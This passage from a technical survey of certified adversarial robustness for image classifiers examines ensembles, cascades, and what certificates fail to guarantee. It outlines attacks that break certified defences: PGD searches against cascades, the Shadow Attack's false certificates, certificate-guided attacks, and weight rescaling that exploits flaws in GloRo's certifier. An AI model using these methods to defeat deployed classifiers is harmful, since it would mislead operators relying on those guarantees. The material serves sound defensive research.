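Drawing more noisy copies brings the estimated vote share closer to the true one, but however many are drawn, a single member in the example can't get a radius above 0.5. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Horváth and colleagues calculate that going from one network to 50 raises the expected radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many copies raises it by 28%.

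Their measured gains depend on how the members were trained. SmoothAdv is the adversarial training method described earlier, and consistency training trains a network to give similar predictions on different noisy copies of an input.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, σ = 0.5) | Certified at 0.5, one network | At 0.5, ten networks | Certified at 1, one network | At 1, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
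| Added noise | 42.2% | 49.8% | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| Consistency | 48.8% | 49.4% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 46.0% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 38.8% |

Ensembling adds nearly eight points to networks trained only on noisy images, but much less to those whose training already makes their predictions stable under noise. Each figure comes from 500 images, so differences of a point or less mean little. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three consistency-trained networks certified 37.2% of images at radius 1 and 20.2% at radius 3, compared with 35.0% and 16.6% for a single network.

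An ensemble of k networks needs k runs for each vote instead of one. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, measured 17.3 seconds to certify an image with one network and 91.3 seconds with five. Their own ensemble, which has five sets of final layers on one shared network, takes 30.3 seconds.

Horváth and colleagues save computation in two other ways. If the user only needs to know whether a given radius holds, the certifier can start with 100 noisy copies and draw more only if the result is unclear. To keep the overall guarantee, it divides the permitted failure rate among the stages. The ensemble can also stop early on each copy if its first few members agree. Stopping early changes the base classifier slightly, but the theorem covers the changed classifier too. Together, the two methods made certifying a ten-network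 ensemble 67 times faster at radius 0.25 and 24 times faster at radius 1. A single network can also use the staged sampling, so an ensemble is still slower when both use it.

### Conditions on gradients and margins

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that standard ensembles are only slightly more certifiably robust than a single network. They proved that, for an ensemble of smooth models, diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness.

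A simple case with two averaged members shows why. Let their margins be m₁ and m₂, their gradients g₁ and g₂, and let β be the fastest rate at which either gradient can change. The average is robust to every L2 perturbation of length up to ε if

m₁ + m₂ > ε‖g₁ + g₂‖ + βε²

and it can be robust only if

m₁ + m₂ > ε‖g₁ + g₂‖ − βε²

Large margins increase the left side, and gradients that point in different directions add up to a shorter vector. If both margins and both gradient lengths are 1, the gradients are at right angles and β is 0.2, the distance to the boundary is between 1.21 and 1.95. If the gradients point the same way, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.92. The two conditions are the same only for linear members, where β is zero.

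For an ordinary network, β has no useful limit. Averaging any bounded function over Gaussian noise provides one, because it limits how fast the averaged function's slope can change. Like Horváth and colleagues, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the members before smoothing the result. Yang and colleagues also train the members for diverse gradients and large margins. Fang and colleagues object that training several networks already takes a lot of computation, and this fine-tuning adds more.

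### The cascade that looks sound

A cascade combines members that already have certifiers. It tries the members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer with its certificate. If no member can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Wong and colleagues built such cascades in 2018, and trained each new member on the pictures that earlier members couldn't certify.

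This can be unsafe even though every certified answer comes with a valid proof, because the proof covers only the prediction of the member that answered. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a small change to the input can also change which member answers.

A counterexample needs only two members and an input that is a single number. The perturbation budget is 0.1, and a member certifies its answer if its decision boundary is more than 0.1 from the input. Member A predicts "cat" below −0.05 and "dog" above it. Member B predicts "cat" below 0.15 and "dog" above it. The cascade tries A first.

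| Input | Member A | Member B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dog, uncertified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| 0.08 | dog, certified | cat, uncertified | dog, certified |

The cascade guarantees "cat" at input 0 for every change of up to 0.1, yet a change of 0.08 makes it answer "dog". Both members' certificates are correct. B still predicts "cat" at 0.08, but the cascade no longer uses its prediction. Trying B first doesn't help, because B has no certificate at 0.08 and the cascade moves on to A.

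An attacker can exploit a cascade by finding either of two kinds of nearby input. In the first, a member that was wrong on the original picture can certify its answer, and no earlier member can. In the second, no member before the last can certify its answer, and the last member is wrong. Mangal and colleagues used PGD to search for both kinds of input on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The table gives six of the 15 results.

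| Cascade | Claimed certified accuracy | Share of those pictures the attack broke | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy of the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% | 58.02% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% | 43.96% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% | 16.04% |
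| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% | 51.65% |

For all 15 cascades, accuracy under attack fell below certified accuracy, which is supposed to be a lower bound. The attacks used a faster substitute for the real certifier, which was slow to run at every step, so they were not the strongest available. On one MNIST cascade, attacking with the real certifier lowered accuracy to 4.93%, compared with 7.67% with the substitute.

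Mangal and colleagues also write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than its best member's certified accuracy. Their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack stayed above its best member's certified accuracy, so the cascades may be more robust there, though no one has proved it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a weaker but valid guarantee for a related cascade. It bounds the share of all inputs on which an attacker can cause an error, but gives no proof for a particular input. Within the attack budget, a member with a sound certifier can only abstain or repeat the answer it gave on the original input. An attack through that member therefore succeeds only if the member was wrong on the original input, and training can make such errors rare.

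### A sound vote

Mangal and colleagues also propose a voting rule that is sound. The class with the most votes wins, and the ensemble certifies it if

certified votes for the winner > certified votes for any other class + all uncertified votes

Only the uncertified members can change their answers within the budget, and at worst they all switch to the same rival. With five members, three certified votes for "cat" are enough even if the other two are uncertified. At 0 in the counterexample, "cat" has one certified vote and there is one uncertified vote, so the rule correctly gives no certificate.

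Voting can certify more pictures than any member does alone. Suppose each of three members certifies 50 of 100 pictures, and exactly two members certify each of the first 75. The vote then certifies those 75. If all three members certify the same 50 pictures, the vote certifies only those 50. If each member certifies fewer pictures and no two members overlap, the vote certifies none.

In practice, the members had either too little overlap or too much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an equal vote among the members of a cascade certified only 18.07% of pictures, compared with 52.65% for the best member, because Wong and colleagues had trained the members on different pictures. Learned voting weights restored the 52.65%, but only by giving almost all the weight to one member. Mangal and colleagues then trained three members on the full training set in each of eight settings. These members were too similar,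 and in every setting an equal vote certified fewer pictures than the best single network, with the gap ranging from slight to substantial.

### Voting over random weights

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, randomly change a network's weights as well as its input and take a majority vote over the resulting predictions, so the ensemble's members are noisy versions of one network. Their theorem bounds the vote's error rate on new data, even if an attacker changes each input within a certain radius. The bound covers the whole data distribution and holds with high probability over the choice of training set, whereas ordinary smoothing certifies one input at a time.

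The bound and the radius both depend on the spectral norms of the network's layers. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that keeps these norms small by making the weight vectors in a layer less alike, and report better certified robustness with little extra training time. Their bound on the error includes a term known only up to a constant factor, so it is more useful for explaining what reduces the error than for calculating a guarantee for a particular network.

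### CEAR: a valid certificate and a weak attack test

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine smoothing with two ideas that have a poor record as defences. They train five networks by distillation, with different temperatures and amounts of noise, and say they do this to obfuscate gradients and class scores. The ensemble adds noise again when it classifies a picture, to make attacks harder. It then combines the members' probabilities, either by giving more weight to members with higher certified accuracy or by taking their geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme members can't move far.

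The certificate is valid whether or not the gradients are informative, because it comes from applying Cohen and colleagues' theorem with the ensemble as the base classifier. But it applies to the vote over many noisy copies of the input, not to a single noisy pass through the five networks.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the best version of CEAR certified 25% of pictures at radius 1, compared with 15% for the single smoothed network in the same paper. That baseline is weak, since Horváth and colleagues certified 22.0% with one network of the same architecture and noise level, and 36.0% with one trained for consistency. The CEAR results also contain an error. One baseline's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, which is impossible because any picture certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one.

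The attack tests give much less reason for confidence. Sadig and colleagues attacked one member at a time and fooled the ensemble 46% of the time at an L∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.56% for a single smoothed network attacked directly. The lower rate shows that adversarial examples transfer imperfectly between the members. An attacker with full knowledge would attack all five members at once and average the gradients over the added noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier random defences. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the tests also omitted the one that needs no gradients, which is the most likely to expose a defence designed to obfuscate them.

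The certificate guarantees a far lower accuracy at that budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03 moves it an L2 distance of 1.66. The weighted version of CEAR, with σ = 1, certified 15% of pictures at radius 1.5 and 10% at 1.75, so its proven accuracy against changes of that size is between 10% and 15%.

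## What a certificate does not guarantee

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same class to every input within a stated distance of the one it received. Concluding that the prediction is safe to act on requires further assumptions, any of which can fail while the theorem holds. The prediction must be correct, the attacker must stay within the stated distance, and the true class must not change within it. The certifier's code must also compute what the theorem describes, and the inputs in use must resemble the test pictures. The guarantee itself can be false in two cases described earlier, because smoothing permits a small failure rate and a cascade can combine valid certificates into an invalid one.

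### Stable predictions can be wrong

In a position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. Under randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.34, at every input. The certificates are all true, because no perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Yet on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, the classifier is right only 10% of the time.

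Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so for this classifier it would also be 10%, which exposes the problem. But calculating it requires the right answers, which are available for a test set and not for a new input. When the classifier is in use, the operator sees only a class and a radius. Brau and colleagues write that if a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong on nearby inputs. They add that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

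A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has altered the input. Suppose the input is a single number, and the classifier predicts "cat" below 0.3 and "dog" above it. If an attacker moves a cat from 0 to 0.6, the prediction "dog" is correctly certified as stable within a radius of 0.3, and the classifier is right about the nearest input with a different prediction. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that if a classifier is wrong about the original input and right about a close neighbour, it is unclear which of the two is the adversarial example.

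If an attacker has a known limit, a certificate can show that an attack did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked is therefore too strong. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most 0.2, and the classifier receives 0.6 and predicts "dog" with a certified radius of 0.3. The original input must have been between 0.4 and 0.8, and the classifier predicts "dog" throughout that range. Even if someone altered the input, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker in the earlier example succeeded only by moving the input three times as far as this limit allows. How far the certificate can be trusted therefore depends on how far the assumed limit can be trusted.

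### False certificates from large but subtle changes

An attacker can exceed the limit without making an obvious change. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack, which looks for a large perturbation that a person would overlook. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

loss for the wrong class + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

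C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV measures the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, and D measures the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each penalty counts. The penalties favour soft patches of light and shade over coloured speckle. Such changes can look slight even when their norm is large. For example, raising every value in an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 1.52.

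Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the picture, so that most votes go to the wrong class and the altered picture gets a certificate. It found an adversarial example for every test picture on which the classifier did not abstain. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Smoothed classifier | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
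| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false certificates have larger radii on average. Their results support this on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. On ImageNet they tried only ten of the 1,000 classes as targets, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

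The paper also reports attacks on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, using the certifier's own training loss. For the larger CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, an average of 46.1% of unaltered images received the right class and a certificate. After the attack, 50.2% received a wrong class and a certificate. At 8/255, the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. The paper's text says that only about 15% received false certificates at 2/255, which contradicts its table.

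These certificates are all correct about distance, because the altered pictures lie outside the budget around the originals. The evidence that people would overlook the changes consists of example pictures, not a test with viewers. The attack does show that the certified radius is a poor measure of confidence, since the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures had larger radii, on average, than the genuine ones.

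### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller perturbations. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, attack smoothed classifiers in two stages:

1. While the prediction is unchanged, follow the gradient that narrows the lead of the top class, and make each step slightly longer than the certified radius. A shorter step cannot change the prediction.
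2. Once the prediction changes, use the certificate for the wrong class. The classifier gives that class to every input within the new radius, so the attacker can move back towards the original by almost the full radius and still succeed. Repeat from the new point.

Suppose the original input is 0, the decision boundary is at 0.5, and the certified radius at 0 is 0.40. The attacker jumps to 0.44, where the prediction is still right, and then takes a step of 0.1 to 0.54, where the prediction is wrong and the certified radius is 0.03. Moving back by 0.027 gives 0.513. If the radius there is 0.01, the attacker can move back to 0.504, a perturbation less than 1% larger than the smallest one that could change the prediction.

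The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The median sizes cover only successful attacks.

| Pictures | Success, guided attack | Success, PGD | Median L2 size, guided attack | Median L2 size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On ImageNet, the guided attack took 4.5 seconds per picture and PGD took 51.5, but the guided attack succeeded less often. It may have succeeded mainly on the easier pictures, which would make its median perturbation smaller. Comparing each perturbation with the picture's certified radius partly corrects for this. By that measure, the guided attack's perturbations were typically 127% larger than the radius and PGD's were 211% larger.

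The results also indicate how tight the certificates are. On CIFAR-10, the guided attack's perturbations were typically 56% larger than the certified radius, so the true distance to the nearest change of class lies between these two values.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators keep certificates secret and release only the predicted class. Withholding only the radius is not enough, because anyone who has the vote shares and knows σ can calculate it. The attack still outperformed the others when it used an estimate of σ.

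The later position paper goes further, arguing that using certification at all may compromise security. The experiments don't support this, because they compare different attacks on the same smoothed classifier rather than a smoothed classifier with an undefended one. The certificates also remain valid, since every successful perturbation is larger than the certified radius. A white-box attacker already has the network and can run the certifier, so keeping certificates secret helps only against attackers who depend on what the operator publishes.

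### A radius in one norm is smaller in another

An attacker may measure changes in a different norm from the certifier. An L2 radius shrinks by a factor of √d when converted to L∞, where d is the number of values in the picture. An L2 radius of 1 on an ImageNet picture becomes 0.66/255, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of one brightness step to every value, though it does cover one-step changes to about 43% of them.

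Converting a certificate from L∞ to L2 also weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 8/255 covers perturbations with an L2 norm as large as 1.74 if they change every value equally. But an L2 attacker can concentrate the whole change in one value, so the guaranteed L2 radius is only 8/255, or 0.031. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 would let that attacker change one value by 127/255.

| Certificate | Guaranteed radius in the other norm |
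|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | L∞ 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | L∞ 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | L∞ 0.66/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | L2 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.031 |

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting a certified radius from one norm to another. A radius r in the Lp norm guarantees the same radius in Lq if q is smaller than p, and r × d^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger, where d is the input dimension. They warn that users can have unfounded confidence in a certificate when the attacker uses a different norm from the certifier.

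The rule gives only the limit of what has been proved, so a network with a certified L2 radius of 1 may well resist L∞ changes much larger than 0.66/255. Designers can certify in the norm they expect the attacker to use, or issue several certificates for the same prediction, but each extra certificate takes more computation. Rotations still need separate certificates.

### When the true class changes

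Even within the certified radius, keeping the same prediction can be a mistake. Suppose painting nine black pixels white turns a handwritten "3" into an "8". Each pixel value changes by 1, so the two pictures are an L2 distance of 3 apart. If a classifier labels the first picture correctly and certifies a radius larger than 3, it must mislabel the second one as "3". In general, the certified radii of two pictures of different classes can't add up to more than the distance between them unless the classifier mislabels at least one of the pictures.

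*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In the usual, sensitivity-based kind, a small change to the input alters the model's prediction but not the true class, while in the invariance-based kind it alters the true class but not the prediction. The paper presents small perturbations that provably leave certified models' predictions unchanged, even though human labellers assigned the perturbed inputs to a different class. It also shows that defending against sensitivity-based examples reduces a model's accuracy on invariance-based ones, and traces the problem to standard datasets, in which some features that predict the class are too robust.

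Ghiasi and colleagues suspect the same problem in a network trained with SmoothAdv. The network gave many unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures the largest certified radius that the sampling allows. They attribute this to excessive invariance from adversarial training.

The problem depends on the size of the budget. In the example of the two digits, certified radii of up to 1.5 for each picture create no conflict. The designer has to choose a budget small enough that the true class cannot change within it. A proof about the network cannot show that a budget meets this condition, because the true class depends on how people would label the pictures.

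### Faults in a published certifier

A theorem about certificates applies to exact mathematics, but the program that issues them can contain errors the theorem does not cover. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo, the Lipschitz method with an "abstain" class.

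The first flaw is in how the code calculates the Lipschitz constant. It estimates how much each layer can stretch a vector by repeatedly applying the layer's weights and rescaling the result to length 1. When rescaling, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This barely affects ordinary layers, but if the weights are tiny, the length may be smaller than 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimate comes out too low. In a toy network whose first layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% below the true value. Dividing the margin by too small a constant makes the certified radius too large.

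Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that was 98.45% accurate and had no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves much as before, but one layer's weights become tiny. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the certifier had certified all 8,682 as robust. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be no more than about 13%.

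An attacker could use this flaw to publish a network that appears robust but isn't. If the attacker chooses the starting weights, the error can survive robust training.

The second flaw is that when the code compares the top class with the other classes, it excludes every class tied for the top score instead of only the top class itself. If all the scores are equal, no class remains for comparison, and the certifier approves the prediction at any radius. But an input with equal scores lies on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the prediction. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input for which every score is zero. The attack worked on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

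The third flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic, which stores only a limited number of digits and rounds very small results to zero. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and then certified every prediction at every radius, even for an input on the decision boundary.

Rounding can also cause errors with large numbers. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first gives the right answer. A certifier and a network can therefore reach different results if they add numbers in different orders. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein published floating-point attacks on certified robustness in 2024.

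Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz network, uses reduced precision to save computation. Its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the certification step.

### Proving that the certifier is correct

The original method would still be unsound with the three flaws fixed, because repeated multiplication approaches a layer's true stretch factor from below. If the program stops early, the Lipschitz constant is too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the factor from above. It repeatedly replaces the weight matrix M with MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the new matrix's stretch factor. Each replacement squares the stretch factor, so taking one more square root per replacement gives an upper bound for the original matrix.

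The table shows both methods applied to a matrix that doubles one value and leaves another unchanged, so its true stretch factor is 2. The first method starts from two equal values.

| Steps | Estimate from below | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If ten layers each had this matrix and the program stopped after one step, the lower estimate of the spectral norm would make the certified radius about 26% too large. Gram iteration would overestimate the norm and make the radius too small, so the certificate would still hold.

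Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a formal specification. The specification requires that the certifier approve a prediction only if no input within the radius gets a different class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

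On small networks, the verified certifier certifies nearly as many pictures as the original code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test pictures at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks found no adversarial example for another 1.72% of the pictures. Once the Lipschitz constants are known, certifying a prediction takes about eight milliseconds.

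Verified certification code doesn't yet extend to competitive image classifiers. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz constants took 19 hours to calculate, and the network had 57.7% accuracy on unattacked pictures and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. LipNeXt reaches 73.2% certified accuracy at the same radius without extra data, but its code is unverified. The proof also has a gap, because the specification describes a network that uses exact arithmetic, while the real network uses floating-point arithmetic.

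*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the mathematical rules a certifier uses to pass bounds through a network, rather than the certifier's code. The designer writes these rules in a small special-purpose language, and an automatic solver looks for a case where a unit's true output falls outside its calculated bounds.

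For a ReLU unit with an input z between l and u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is a sound upper bound on the output. If a designer wrote uz/(u − l) by mistake, the bound for l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1 would be 0.5, although the unit outputs 1. One such counterexample is enough to reject the rule. If a solver proves that there are none, the rule is sound for networks of any architecture.

Singh and colleagues chose to verify a certifier's mathematical rules because the libraries people use are large and hard to verify directly. ProveSound can therefore show that the rules are sound, but not that a library implements them correctly. The Dafny proof covers the code, but only for one small certifier.

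### Shifted data, poisoned training and forced abstention

A test set shows how a network performs on inputs like those in the set. If the inputs change after deployment, each certificate still holds for its own input, but the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies may be quite different. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over to other data, citing evidence that datasets reflect the places and cultures they come from.

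What a radius means also depends on the dataset. A radius of 2 around a picture might contain all the other pictures in one dataset and none in another. Cullen and colleagues suggest mapping the range of possible inputs to see which parts a test set covers and where it needs new examples.

Certificates for small changes to an input also take the trained network as given, so they don't protect against poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data and labels them "speed limit". A network that learns this rule may still classify ordinary stop signs correctly and with large certified radii. When someone puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign, the certifier may correctly certify the "speed limit" prediction as stable. Researchers have developed separate certificates against poisoned training data.

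An attacker who can't change a prediction may still remove its certificate. In a Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance t reduces the certified radius by at most t. Suppose an operator accepts only predictions with a certified radius of at least 36/255, and an attacker can move the input by 36/255. To guarantee that the input still passes after the attack, its original radius has to be at least 72/255.

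The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network, trained without generated data, certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. The share certified at 72/255 must lie between these figures. For the remaining pictures, the attacker might be able to force an abstention, which matters if the system has to act or people have to review every rejected picture.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal a user can act on, but unattacked pictures often lack certificates too. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classifies 57.0% of unattacked pictures correctly but has a certified accuracy of only 41.2% at 36/255. If an operator treated every missing certificate as a warning, at least 15.8% of all unattacked pictures would trigger a warning despite being classified correctly.

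### The case for a limited proof

A sound certificate covers every attack within its threat model, including ones not yet invented. Testing can't do this, and many tested defences have failed against later attacks. None of the attacks above changed a prediction within a correctly calculated radius. The false certificates of Ghiasi and colleagues and the guided attack relied on larger perturbations, and the GloRo exploits relied on faulty code.

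A limited guarantee is most useful when something outside the model limits how much the input can change. For example, a manufacturer who knows a sensor's largest possible error can compare it directly with the certified radius. The limit is much harder to justify when a person chooses the change and can put a sticker on a sign or adjust the lighting.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection may improve security. They worry that users will read "guaranteed" as a promise of complete protection and neglect other precautions, a problem they call security theatre. They compare this with differential privacy, where organisations may be tempted to use a formal guarantee as advertising. Their argument is about how people describe and use certificates, and stating the norm, radius and assumptions clearly would answer much of it. It doesn't show that the proofs are useless to someone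 who understands them.

Certification is still mostly a research subject. Cullen and colleagues write that certification projects remain at low levels of technology readiness, and that published results rarely include the information practitioners need to choose a method. The annual verification competition compares running times and success rates fairly, but only for methods that bound a network's outputs, and there is no equivalent competition for smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

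The position paper also discusses two risk-management documents, the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST. According to Cullen and colleagues, both require continuous monitoring and several kinds of assessment, so a certificate could be only part of the evidence. They suggest that small organisations might satisfy an auditor simply by recording their certificates. Those records would not show that the certificates had stopped any attacks.

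They recommend OpenDP, an open software library for differential privacy whose developers check both the code and the proofs, as a model for moving into practice. When differential privacy researchers turned to practical use, they began to study rounding errors and found floating-point attacks, as well as side-channel attacks, which exploit information that a running program leaks.
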